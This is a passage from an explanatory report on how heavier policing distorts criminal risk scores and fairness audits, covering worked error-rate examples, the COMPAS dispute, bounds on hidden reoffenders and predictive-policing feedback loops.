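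Yet at the shared cutoff of three arrests, flags in group B are right less often. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that it takes fewer offences to build up the same arrest record where enforcement is heavier. In the worked example, people with exactly three arrests have committed an average of about 6.9 past offences in group A and 5.2 in group B. Their chance of reoffending is 81 percent in group A and 61 percent in group B. For people in group B with four arrests, the chance is 82 percent, so four arrests there indicate about the same risk as three in group A.

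Although police detect twice as much in group B, its cutoff needs to be only about one arrest higher than group A's to reflect a similar risk of reoffending. Doubling the cutoff to six would catch only 8 percent of group B's reoffenders. In both groups, reoffenders average three times as many arrests as non-reoffenders, so each arrest triples the odds that a person will reoffend. A person with no arrests has a 14 percent chance of reoffending in group A but only a 5 percent chance in group B, because a clean record is stronger evidence against reoffending where police detect more. One extra arrest raises the odds by roughly enough to make up for this difference.

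Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem "feature bias". They argue that if outcomes are accurately measured, fitting a separate model to each group can give past arrests the right weight. In the worked example, four arrests in group B would count about as much as three in group A, so rescaling the arrest counts can correct the problem.

### When extra arrests say nothing about reoffending

Now suppose police detect 25 percent of offences in both groups, but in group B they also make an average of 0.5 extra arrests per person, unrelated to how much that person has offended. Some might be mistaken arrests or arrests of bystanders. Others could be for real conduct unrelated to the outcome, such as drug possession when a score is meant to predict violence.

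Non-reoffenders in group B again average one arrest, so their false positive rate at a cutoff of three is still 8.0 percent. But reoffenders now average two arrests instead of three, so far fewer of them reach the cutoff.

| | Cutoff | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 1.4% | 19% | 85% |
| Group B, fuller records | 3 | 8.0% | 58% | 75% |
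| Group B, fuller records | 4 | 1.9% | 35% | 89% |
| Group B, unrelated arrests | 3 | 8.0% | 32% | 63% |
| Group B, unrelated arrests | 4 | 1.9% | 14% | 76% |

Raising the cutoff to four again brings group B's false positive rate close to group A's. But with unrelated arrests, group B's flags are less reliable than group A's and catch fewer reoffenders, whereas with fuller records they were more reliable and caught more.

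Adding arrests at random to group A's records would make them like group B's. A court could use these altered records to make any prediction it can make from group B's records, and do so equally well. No cutoff or formula can restore the information lost, because the records don't show which arrests were unrelated to offending.

The next table shows the loss. It gives the chance that a person with exactly that many arrests will reoffend.

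| Recorded arrests | Group A | Group B, fuller records | Group B, unrelated arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 15% | 24% |
| 2 | 59% | 34% | 39% |
| 3 | 81% | 61% | 56% |
| 4 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | 83% |

When some arrests are unrelated to offending, each arrest doubles the odds of reoffending instead of tripling them. Five arrests in group B then indicate as much risk as three in group A, and a cutoff of five would catch only 5 percent of group B's reoffenders. A separate model for group B would still give accurate probabilities, but it would distinguish reoffenders from non-reoffenders less well.

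The false positive rate is 8.0 percent in both cases, so it alone cannot be used to tell which problem a score has. A better test is how well the score ranks people. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, counting ties as half. In the worked example, the AUC is 0.75 in group A. In group B, it is 0.84 with fuller records and 0.71 with unrelated arrests.

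Corbett-Davies and Goel also found in real data that a score can rank people about equally well within two groups and still have unequal false positive rates. They built a model to predict violent rearrest in Broward County, Florida. Its AUC, which measures ranking accuracy, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. To equalize the false positive rates at a fixed cutoff, they had to blur the scores of Black defendants until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. A higher false positive rate therefore need not mean a less informative score, although the result does not show that the records were equally informative about crime, because the outcome was rearrest.

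Noise can also cause unequal errors when it affects everyone equally. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, added the same amount of noise to everyone's data. Prediction errors became more unequal in datasets where the groups had different distributions, but not where the distributions were similar. In the worked example, by contrast, the groups' conduct is the same and only group B's data has noise.

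Real policing probably does some of both. Suppose police in group B detect 37.5 percent of offences and also make 0.25 unrelated arrests per person. Non-reoffenders still average one arrest, and the false positive rate at a cutoff of three is again 8.0 percent. If a court adjusted group B's cutoff to match group A's false positive rate, using the same kind of lottery as before, the score would flag 20 percent of reoffenders in group B and 19 percent in group A. The gain from fuller records and the loss from unrelated arrests nearly cancel out.

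### Pollanen's "Surveillance Ceiling"

Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, from the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, contains a general theorem about this problem. Pollanen calls it the "Surveillance Ceiling". It concerns a score that counts yes-or-no risk factors, such as whether someone has a previous conviction, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The two groups have the same true base rate.
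- Among non-reoffenders, each factor is present with probability p_A in group A and a higher probability p_B in group B.
- The score raises a flag when the share of factors present reaches a cutoff θ, which is higher than both p_A and p_B.
- The factors are independent of one another, or at most weakly dependent.
- Reoffenders have the same distribution of factors in both groups.

Under these assumptions, the ratio of the false positive rates grows exponentially with the number of factors. For independent factors, if k is the number of factors and q_A and q_B are the false positive rates, then as k grows

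(1/k) × log(q_B / q_A) → D(θ, p_A) − D(θ, p_B)

where

D(θ, p) = θ log(θ/p) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − p))

D measures how far the cutoff lies above the share of factors a non-reoffender usually has. It is zero when the cutoff equals that share and rises as they move apart. p_B is closer to the cutoff than p_A, so the right-hand side is positive.

The proof uses a standard bound on the probability of rare events. Let N be the number of factors a person has. For any positive number t, the chance that N reaches kθ is at most the average of e^(tN) divided by e^(tkθ). When the factors are independent, that average is the product of k identical terms, so the best choice of t gives a bound of e^(−kD), which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem shows that the true probability shrinks at the same exponential rate. The ratio of group B's false positive rate to group A's therefore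 grows roughly like e raised to k times the difference between the two values of D.

The second half of the theorem concerns predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. Because reoffenders have the same factors in both groups, the score flags the same share of them in each at any cutoff. Group B's higher false positive rate therefore means a lower likelihood ratio and, with equal base rates, a lower predictive value. Pollanen concludes that the best predictive value a court can achieve is lower for the more heavily policed group, and that changing the cutoff cannot make up the difference.

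For example, suppose each factor is present in 15 percent of non-reoffenders in group A and 35 percent in group B, and the score flags anyone with at least half the factors. With ten independent factors, the false positive rate is 1.0 percent in group A and 24.9 percent in group B, a ratio of 25. With twenty, the rates are 0.025 and 12.2 percent, a ratio of about 490. Adding ten factors multiplies the ratio by about 19, close to the 18 that the formula predicts.

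The exponential growth requires continually adding factors that policing makes more common in group B. Actual scores have few factors. The PSA's scale for new arrests has seven, including age. Pollanen accepts that the effect is weaker if policing inflates only some factors, and that the exact predictions do not apply to scores that give factors different weights.

Pollanen illustrates the theorem with ten factors that have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. The numbers come from parameters Pollanen chose, except in a separate check on COMPAS data.

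| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with each factor | 15% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Predictive value at a 3% base rate | 64% | 11% |
| People detained per offence prevented | 1.6 | 9.1 |

The gap depends heavily on the cutoff, which Pollanen does not state. With ten independent factors and the same shares of 15 and 35 percent, the ratio of false positive rates is about 10 at a cutoff of four factors, 25 at five and 69 at six. The thirteenfold gap in the table therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not an estimate for any real score.

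The factors can also be correlated, because a single drug search can add several at once. If all ten always appeared together, counting all ten would be no more informative than counting one, and the ratio would be only 35 to 15, or 2.3. Even a modest correlation can stop the exponential growth if every pair of factors shares it, as in Pollanen's table. The share of factors present then still varies from person to person no matter how many factors the score counts, so false positives need not become exponentially rare in either group.

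### Whether reoffenders' records stay the same

The assumption that reoffenders have the same records in both groups is the hardest to defend. Police do not know who will reoffend, so stopping more people should add to reoffenders' records as well. In the worked example, reoffenders in group A average 1.5 arrests, while those in group B average 3 in the version with fuller records and 2 in the version with unrelated arrests.

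The theorem's assumption would hold only if group B's reoffenders stayed at 1.5 arrests while its non-reoffenders rose from 0.5 to 1. At a cutoff of three, the score would still have a false positive rate of 8.0 percent, but it would flag only 19 percent of reoffenders. Its predictive value would be 51 percent, lower than the 63 percent when unrelated arrests fall on everyone and the 75 percent when the extra arrests record real offences.

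The main conclusion still holds when everyone is subject to unrelated arrests, because group B's records are still a noisier version of group A's and no cutoff can correct for the extra noise. With fuller records, only part of the conclusion holds. At any shared cutoff, flags are still right less often in group B than in group A. But a cutoff of four in group B has a higher predictive value than a cutoff of three in group A (89 percent versus 85 percent) and also catches more reoffenders.

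Pollanen tests the assumption by raising the share of group B's reoffenders who have each factor from 68 to 75 percent. Sensitivity in group B rises from 62 to about 72 percent, but the gap in likelihood ratios narrows only from about thirteenfold to twelvefold, and the gap in predictive values from about sixfold to fivefold.

This change is small compared with the one Pollanen assumes for non-reoffenders, whose share with each factor rises from 15 to 35 percent. Suppose a factor is present whenever police have detected at least one offence of a certain kind, and the number detected follows a Poisson distribution. Raising the share from 15 to 35 percent then requires about 2.65 times as much detection. The same increase in detection would raise the share of reoffenders with the factor from 68 to 95 percent, well above the 75 percent that Pollanen tests.

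With ten independent factors, the result reverses at practical cutoffs. A cutoff of five in group A gives a false positive rate of 1.0 percent and a sensitivity of 94 percent. A cutoff of eight in group B gives 0.5 percent and 99 percent, which is better on both measures. Group A still has the highest likelihood ratio at any cutoff, but only at a cutoff of ten, which identifies just 2 percent of group A's reoffenders.

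Pollanen says that the size of the effect depends on the assumptions and calls for studies comparing the likelihood ratios that scores can achieve in groups with different levels of enforcement. Pollanen's earlier surveillance paper models only innocent people, so it can't settle the question. It argues that separate cutoffs encode unequal surveillance in another form, and that only equal surveillance can make outcomes equal. That criticism is fair if the extra records are noise, but if they record real offences, a higher cutoff for group B corrects for its members having offended less than people in the other group with the same number of arrests.

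The same arrest can have both effects within one risk assessment, such as the PSA. Most drug arrests probably record real drug offences, so for a score that predicts any new offence, heavier drug enforcement is at least partly a problem of scale. For a score that predicts violence, the same arrests add noise to the extent that drug use is unrelated to violence.

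## How counting rearrests instead of reoffences distorts the measured gap

So far the worked example has counted everyone who reoffends, but researchers can check a real score only against rearrests. If police catch a larger share of group B's reoffenders than of group A's, flags can look more reliable in group B even when they are less reliable there. The long dispute over COMPAS was about error rates measured using rearrests.

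### The worked example with rearrest data

Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 300 reoffend, and the score flags anyone with three or more past arrests. Suppose police rearrest 40 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 70 percent of those in group B, whatever their scores. These shares roughly fit the detection rates used for past offences, which were 25 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. At those rates, someone who commits two new offences has a 44 percent chance of at least one arrest in group A and a 75 percent chance in group B.

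Police then rearrest 120 people in group A and 210 in group B. The other 180 reoffenders in group A and 90 in group B are hidden reoffenders, whom the data record as non-reoffenders. If the score flagged them, they count as false positives, even though the flag was correct. In group A, the score flags about 10 of the 700 true non-reoffenders and about 34 of the 180 hidden reoffenders. The measured false positive rate among the group's 880 recorded non-reoffenders is therefore about 5.1 percent, and most of those false positives are people who did reoffend.

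| | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 1.4% | 5.1% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Sensitivity | 19% | 19% | 58% | 58% |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 34% | 75% | 53% |
| Likelihood ratio | 13.3 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Reoffenders among people without a flag | 26% | 10% | 16% | 12% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

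Counting rearrests instead of reoffences leaves only sensitivity unchanged. The ratio between the groups' false positive rates falls from 5.6 to 2.7, while the difference grows from about 7 to about 9 percentage points. The order of the predictive values reverses, so group B's flags appear to be right much more often than group A's when they are actually right less often. The order of the likelihood ratios also reverses.

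### How the measured rates depend on detection

Let p be the true base rate, f the true false positive rate, s the sensitivity and d the share of reoffenders whom police rearrest. People recorded as non-reoffenders include the true ones, a share 1 − p of the group, and the hidden reoffenders, a share p(1 − d). Together they make up 1 − pd of the group. The score flags a share f of the first and s of the second, so

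measured FPR = [(1 − p) × f + p(1 − d) × s] / (1 − pd)

The measured false positive rate is a weighted average of the true false positive rate, f, and the score's sensitivity, s. If h is the share of recorded non-reoffenders who are hidden reoffenders, meaning they reoffended but were not rearrested, the measured rate is f + h(s − f). Hidden reoffenders therefore raise the measured rate whenever the score flags reoffenders more often than non-reoffenders. In group A, h is 20 percent, which adds 3.6 points to a true rate of 1.4 percent. In group B, h is 11 percent, but the score flags a much larger share of the hidden reoffenders, so they add 5.7 points to a true rate of 8.0 percent.

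Predictive value has a simpler formula:

measured PPV = d × true PPV

Group A's true predictive value is 1.13 times group B's, so group B's measured value becomes the higher one if police catch more than 1.13 times as large a share of reoffenders in group B as in group A. If police caught 45 percent of group B's reoffenders instead of 70 percent, the measured predictive value would be 34 percent in both groups. The score would then pass a test of equal predictive value, even though the true values were 85 percent for group A and 75 percent for group B.

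These formulas hold only if police catch reoffenders at the same rate whatever their scores. That may not be true, because officers may watch people with long records more closely, and then every measure in the table could be distorted. Suppose police still rearrest 40 percent of group A's reoffenders overall, but 70 percent of those who were flagged and only a third of the others. Measured sensitivity would then be 33 percent instead of the true 19, and the measured false positive rate would be 3.1 percent.

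Wrongful arrests cause a different error. If police in group B also arrested 5 percent of non-reoffenders at random, the measured false positive rate would rise only from 13.7 to 13.9 percent. Measured sensitivity would fall from 58 to 51 percent, because the score had correctly not flagged most of those people.

### What an auditor would conclude

An auditor with only rearrest data would find a gap in false positive rates and try to explain it. Chouldechova's identity expresses the ratio of two groups' false positive rates as the product of three factors.

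| Group B relative to group A | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the outcome, p / (1 − p) | 1.0 | 1.95 |
| Wrong flags per right flag | 1.85 | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| False positive rate (product) | 5.6 | 2.7 |

If the auditor took group A's measured figures and changed only the base rate from 12 to 21 percent, the false positive rate would rise from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. The difference in base rates would then seem to explain more than half of the gap, even though the groups reoffend equally often. The auditor would also find flags more reliable in group B than in group A, and might conclude that the score was too lenient toward group B.

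The arithmetic in such an audit is correct for rearrest, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a finding about reoffending. An auditor could not detect this mistake from the rearrest data alone and would need outside evidence about how many reoffenders police miss in each group.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* started the best-known argument about a risk score in May 2016. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and kept only those from the pretrial stage. It matched them to court records by name and date of birth, then counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist. It did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated defendants who scored 5 or more ("medium" or "high") as flagged. The table gives its counts for defendants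 with two years of follow-up.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flag, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| No flag, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| No flag, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely to be flagged. In the worked example, the ratio is also larger at a higher cutoff.

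In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and was later renamed equivant, rejected the conclusion that the score was racially biased. It argued that false positive rates were the wrong test. High-risk flags were correct about equally often for both races, and the score ranked people about equally well within each. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, describes this as a claim that the score was equally accurate where it mattered, in the high-risk predictions that lead the state to use coercion.

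*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in the screening-date cutoff had put too many recidivists in ProPublica's data, raising the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The extra recidivists raise the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but they hardly change the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on, because each of these is a share of people with the same recorded outcome.

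Researchers then argued that the two findings were compatible. Chouldechova called the error gaps a direct consequence of the difference in recorded base rates, 51 and 39 percent, because flags were about equally reliable for both races. Corbett-Davies and Goel added that differences in how risk is spread within each group can also produce error gaps, even when every estimate is accurate.

### What the base-rate argument assumes

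This argument shows that unequal false positive rates alone do not prove a score unfair. The conclusion holds when the outcome is rearrest, whatever caused the arrests.

Reaching the same conclusion about reoffending requires assuming that the recorded rates reflect real differences in conduct. Corbett-Davies and Goel reported that police had rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants in Broward County for violent offences. They called these figures approximations, but thought they suggested real differences between the groups. The worked example happens to have the same recorded base rates, even though its two groups reoffend equally often.

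They trusted their figures because arrests for violence seem to track offending much better than drug arrests do. They also described inaccurate outcome data as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Their defence is therefore stronger for a score that predicts violence than for the COMPAS score at the centre of the dispute, which predicts any new misdemeanor or felony.

If equal shares of both groups reoffended, police would have to catch about 1.3 times as large a share of Black reoffenders as of white reoffenders to produce the whole gap between 51 and 39 percent. That is well below the ratio of 2 or more found for drug offences in most counties, but above the ratio of nearly 1 found for serious violence. New arrests in Broward County were a mix of offence types, and people who reoffend repeatedly are likely to be caught eventually in either group, which narrows the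 difference. A ratio of 1.3 is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it existed there.

Chouldechova found that among defendants charged with misdemeanors, Black defendants had higher false positive rates than white defendants with similar numbers of past offences. This comparison has the same weakness as the overall figures, because police may still miss a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders with the same record.

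### How hidden reoffenders could change the COMPAS figures

In their 2020 paper on arrest data, Fogliato and colleagues calculated how far true error rates can differ from measured ones, without assuming anything about which reoffenders police miss. They assumed that everyone police rearrested had reoffended and, in their main analysis, that police had caught every Black reoffender. The second assumption is not literally true, but it lets the number of white reoffenders who were not rearrested represent how much larger a share of reoffenders police miss among white defendants than among Black defendants.

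Suppose the data record N people in a group as non-reoffenders, F of whom have flags, and H of the N are hidden reoffenders. Removing the hidden reoffenders leaves N − H true non-reoffenders. If all H have flags, F − H wrong flags remain, and if none of them do, all F remain. The true false positive rate therefore lies between these limits:

(F − H) / (N − H) ≤ true FPR ≤ F / (N − H)

If H is larger than F, the lower limit is zero. The paper's Theorem 3.2 gives this result and similar ones for the false negative rate and predictive value. The data can't narrow these limits without further assumptions, because each limit corresponds to a possible arrangement of the hidden reoffenders.

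The researchers then calculated how the COMPAS gaps would change if the two groups had reoffended at the same rate, an assumption the data do not confirm. For white defendants to match the 51 percent recorded for Black defendants, about 12 percent of all white defendants (296 of 2,454 in ProPublica's counts) would need to have reoffended without being rearrested.

The counts include 1,488 white defendants recorded as non-reoffenders, and the score flagged 349 of them. Removing the 296 hidden reoffenders leaves 1,192. If the score flagged all 296, 53 wrong flags remain and the actual false positive rate is 4.4 percent. If it flagged none of them, the rate is 349 out of 1,192, or 29.3 percent. The next table applies the same method to the other measures. Its middle column assumes that the score flags 52 percent of hidden reoffenders, the same share as among the white reoffenders police caught.

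| | White, measured | White, equal detection at every score | White, possible range | Black, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 16% | 4–29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 77% | 59–94% | 63% |

Under these assumptions, the COMPAS gap in false positive rates would remain even if the two groups reoffended at the same rate, contrary to a common suggestion. Even the top of the white range is 16 points below the Black rate, and in the middle case the gap grows from 21 to 29 points. Fogliato and colleagues found that the true disparities are larger than the measured ones for most ways the hidden reoffenders could be distributed.

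The true white false positive rate could be higher than the measured 23 percent only if the score flagged hidden reoffenders less often than it flags white defendants with no new arrest overall. Hidden reoffenders may well have lower scores than reoffenders whom police catch, since people who avoid arrest now may have avoided it before and so have shorter records. A true rate between 16 and 23 percent therefore seems likelier than one near either limit. The gaps in false positive and false negative rates can't both shrink. If most hidden reoffenders weren't flagged, the false positive gap narrows, but white defendants' false negative rate rises further above that of Black defendants.

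Northpointe's defence is more sensitive to missing data. If just 33 of the hidden white reoffenders had been flagged, the predictive value would be the same for white and Black defendants. If more had been flagged, flags would be right more often for white defendants. In the middle case, the predictive value is 77 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants, so a flag would be considerably less reliable for a Black defendant, contrary to what the arrest data show.

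The range for white defendants depends on the 12-point gap in recorded base rates, which comes from the uncorrected file. If fixing the cutoff mistake lowers both groups' rates by the same proportion, the gap shrinks to about 10 points and the range narrows to 11 to 27 percent.

Police surely miss some Black reoffenders too, and this matters more. A supplement to the 2020 paper accounts for it by calculating the limits on each group's false positive rate separately. If 60 percent of each group reoffended, the data would miss about 506 white and 317 Black reoffenders, and the true false positive rate would be between 0 and 36 percent for white defendants and between 33 and 54 percent for Black defendants. These ranges overlap slightly, so the rates could be equal, but only if almost all the missed Black reoffenders had been flagged and almost none of the missed white ones had. If police caught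 reoffenders within each group at the same rate whatever their scores, the false positive rates would be about 9 percent for white defendants and 39 percent for Black defendants.

### How few missing reoffenders can change a verdict

Fogliato and colleagues also examined calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS passes the usual statistical test of calibration for rearrest. It would fail that test for reoffending if 7 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, meaning people who reoffended but weren't rearrested, whatever their scores. On a different version of the test, COMPAS would fail with 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8, and with only 30 when the researchers required them to be more spread out.

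A score that looks unfair when checked against rearrests may be fair when checked against reoffending. One score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overstate white offenders' risk, because police rearrested them less often than Black offenders with the same score. But if police had missed 6.9 percent of white reoffenders, concentrated at certain scores, white and Black offenders with the same score could have reoffended at equal rates. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data would have made the score less accurate at predicting reoffending and widened the racial gap in scores.

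These are the smallest numbers that could change the result, and they would do so only if the hidden reoffenders had particular scores. They show that passing a calibration test on arrest data is weak evidence of fairness unless detection is nearly equal between the races, but they don't establish that COMPAS is miscalibrated for reoffending or that the Pennsylvania score is calibrated. Ranking accuracy is also uncertain. The measured AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 for both races, but if 12 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

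In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general tool. The user draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables can affect which others, and sets a maximum for how often the recorded outcome may be wrong. Software then searches for the highest and lowest values of an error measure that fit the data and the graph. For a predictor trained on COMPAS data, the tool reproduced the limits in the 2020 paper.

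The researchers then assumed that an arrest depended only on a person's group and whether the person had reoffended. This let them calculate the false negative rate exactly and narrowed the ranges for the other two measures. The worked example makes the same assumption, which is why its sensitivity did not change. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions of this sort can give false confidence, and advise starting with as few assumptions as possible.

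They also reversed the direction of the error, so that every mistake was a false report of reoffending. In ProPublica's counts, about 446 Black defendants with a new arrest would then have committed no new crime, which would lower the Black base rate to the white one. The true false positive rate for Black defendants would be between 36 and 56 percent, still above the 23 percent for white defendants. The gap therefore remains whether undetected white reoffenders or wrongful arrests of Black defendants explain the whole difference in base rates.

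Across 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research, Fawkes and colleagues found that small errors in the data could make a comparison between groups uninformative. These errors affected comparisons of predictive value more than comparisons of false positive or false negative rates. Several kinds of error together had a larger effect. In one test on income data, having 5 percent of outcomes wrong and 5 percent of people missing was enough to raise the upper limit on the gap in error rates to its maximum. Court data can have both problems, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the upper limits describe the worst case, and the real error may be much smaller.

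### Scores trained to predict rearrest

Rearrest data can distort a score as well as an audit, because developers use the same data to decide how much weight to give each item. In the worked example, a group A member with three past arrests is more likely to reoffend than a group B member with the same record (81 versus 61 percent), but less likely to be rearrested (32 versus 43 percent). The separate models that Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest would therefore rate the group B member as riskier if developers trained them on rearrests.

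Suppose a court flagged anyone with a predicted chance of rearrest above 35 percent. People in group A would need four past arrests to be flagged, and people in group B would need three. The true false positive rates would be 0.2 percent for group A and 8.0 percent for group B, a ratio of about 46 instead of 5.6. Using separate models for the two groups would widen the gap here, although it corrects the gap when the outcome data are accurate.

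Weltz's undergraduate thesis, *Over-Policing and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Pomona College, 2019), simulated a similar process. The population was half Black and half white, and the chance of entering crime depended on age, sex and past offences but not on race. White people involved in crime had a 5 percent chance of going to jail each year, or 8 percent if they had a prior offence. For Black people involved in crime, Weltz tried chances from 10 to 30 percent, and added 3 percentage points for those with a prior offence. After ten simulated years, a statistical model used age, sex, race and past offences to predict which of the people already jailed would go to jail again in the next ten.

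Weltz ran the simulation 100 times at each level of policing and tested cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9. At most cutoffs, the false positive rate for Black people rose as their chance of going to jail rose, while the rate for white people showed no similar trend. Weltz attributes the increase to the higher share of Black people who went back to jail. In a separate simulation, the model had no useful information about individuals, so it gave everyone the group's average risk. At a cutoff of 50 percent, the false positive rate jumped from zero to 100 percent once more than half the group had the outcome.

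The thesis is evidence for the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. Weltz chose the jailing rates without fitting them to any real population, and even the lowest setting jailed Black people without a prior offence at twice the white rate. The outcome was a return to jail, so the "false positives" included people who had committed crimes without getting caught. Weltz also acknowledges that the model did not fit the simulated data well and that its overall accuracy differed greatly by race, whereas COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

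## How scores and enforcement can reinforce each other

If records or scores also guide where police patrol and whom officers supervise closely, false positive rates in the more policed group can keep rising even if that group's conduct doesn't change. Researchers have observed several steps of this process separately, but they have seen the gap between groups keep growing only in simulations.

### From a one-way effect to a loop

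The effect described so far runs one way, from enforcement to scores. In a feedback loop, group B's records or scores also bring it more police attention, which raises its detection rate again.

The next table continues the worked example, in which group B's detection rate started at 50 percent. Group B's behavior is the same in every row.

| Detection rate in group B | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Wrong flags per 1,000 people |
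|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0% | 58% | 75% | 56 |
| 60% | 12.1% | 70% | 71% | 84 |
| 75% | 19.1% | 83% | 65% | 134 |

Group A's false positive rate stays at 1.4 percent, so the ratio between the groups' rates grows from 5.6 to 13.3. These figures assume that each detection rate applied throughout people's histories. If police had instead detected 50 percent of offences in the first half of those histories and 75 percent in the second, the other group's false positive rate would be 13.2 percent, because old records slow the feedback loop.

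A feedback loop can form around a place, when police patrol where they recorded crime before, or around a person, when a high score leads to closer supervision. The evidence differs for each step.

| Step | Through places | Through persons |
|---|---|---|
| Past records raise the prediction | Observed | Observed |
| The prediction brings more attention | Observed in Los Angeles | Observed |
| More attention adds records | Mixed evidence | Observed for rule violations |
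| New records raise the next prediction | Built into the software | Built into tools that count those records |
| The gap between groups keeps growing | Simulated | Simulated |

### A model of patrols that follow past records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. PredPol, the best-known product, uses a method adapted from earthquake research. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

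Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced this to a model with one officer, two neighborhoods and an urn of colored balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and each neighborhood has its own color. The model repeats three steps every day:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the neighborhood of that color, and put the ball back.
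2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the neighborhood's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same color.

The neighborhood that the officer doesn't visit adds no balls, however much crime it has.

Suppose both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 10 balls for neighborhood A and 20 for neighborhood B. The share of patrols going to B eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. This level usually falls between a half and five sixths and averages two thirds, which was B's starting share, so on average the loop preserves the initial inequality without increasing it.

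The result changes if the rates differ at all. With crime rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B. The proof depends on how often a visit produces a record, so it would also apply if crime were equal but the officer searched slightly more people in B.

This runaway can take a very long time, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color, B's share of patrols in a typical run reaches two thirds only after about 30,000 recorded crimes, or roughly 800 years of daily visits. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data. In a simulation using drug data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. They compared the two areas with the most recorded crime. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have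 received 57 percent of patrols, but its share approached 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

### Why public reports and reweighting dampen the loop

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports add balls for both neighborhoods every day. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, w the weight the model gives to crimes police discover, and x the long-run share of patrols in B. The urn settles where B's share of patrols equals its share of new records:

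x / (1 − x) = (b / a) × (1 − w + wx) / (1 − wx)

The table gives the result for crime rates of 10 and 11 percent.

| Weight on crimes police discover | Long-run share of patrols in B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

A share of 52 percent would match B's share of crime. When crime rates differ, public reports never fully remove the distortion, but a modest number of them removes most of it. If the rates are equal, giving public reports any weight eventually leads to an even split, whatever the urn held at the start.

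How strongly scores and enforcement reinforce each other depends on the offence. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80 percent of crime reports and police at the scene for about 6 percent. Drug possession usually has no victim to call the police, so records of it depend much more on where officers go. It is also among the offences with the clearest racial gaps in detection.

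Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for the crimes that police discover. If an officer spends 90 percent of days in one neighborhood and 10 percent in the other, the first will produce nine times as many records even when crime is equal. The department can discard 90 percent of the discovered crimes from the first neighborhood and 10 percent from the second, which leaves equal numbers. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime shares, both in the urn and in a version of PredPol. The department would only need to filter the data it enters, without changing the software.

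The correction accounts for how often officers visit a neighborhood, but not for what they do there. If they stop twice as many people per hour in B, the filtered data will still exaggerate B's crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that police discoveries and public reports both track the true crime rate, and warn that their solution may fail otherwise.

### Simulations with real crime records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although survey-based estimates put drug use at similar levels almost everywhere. For each day of 2011, the algorithm selected parts of the city for extra patrols. Black residents would have faced those patrols at about twice the rate of white residents.

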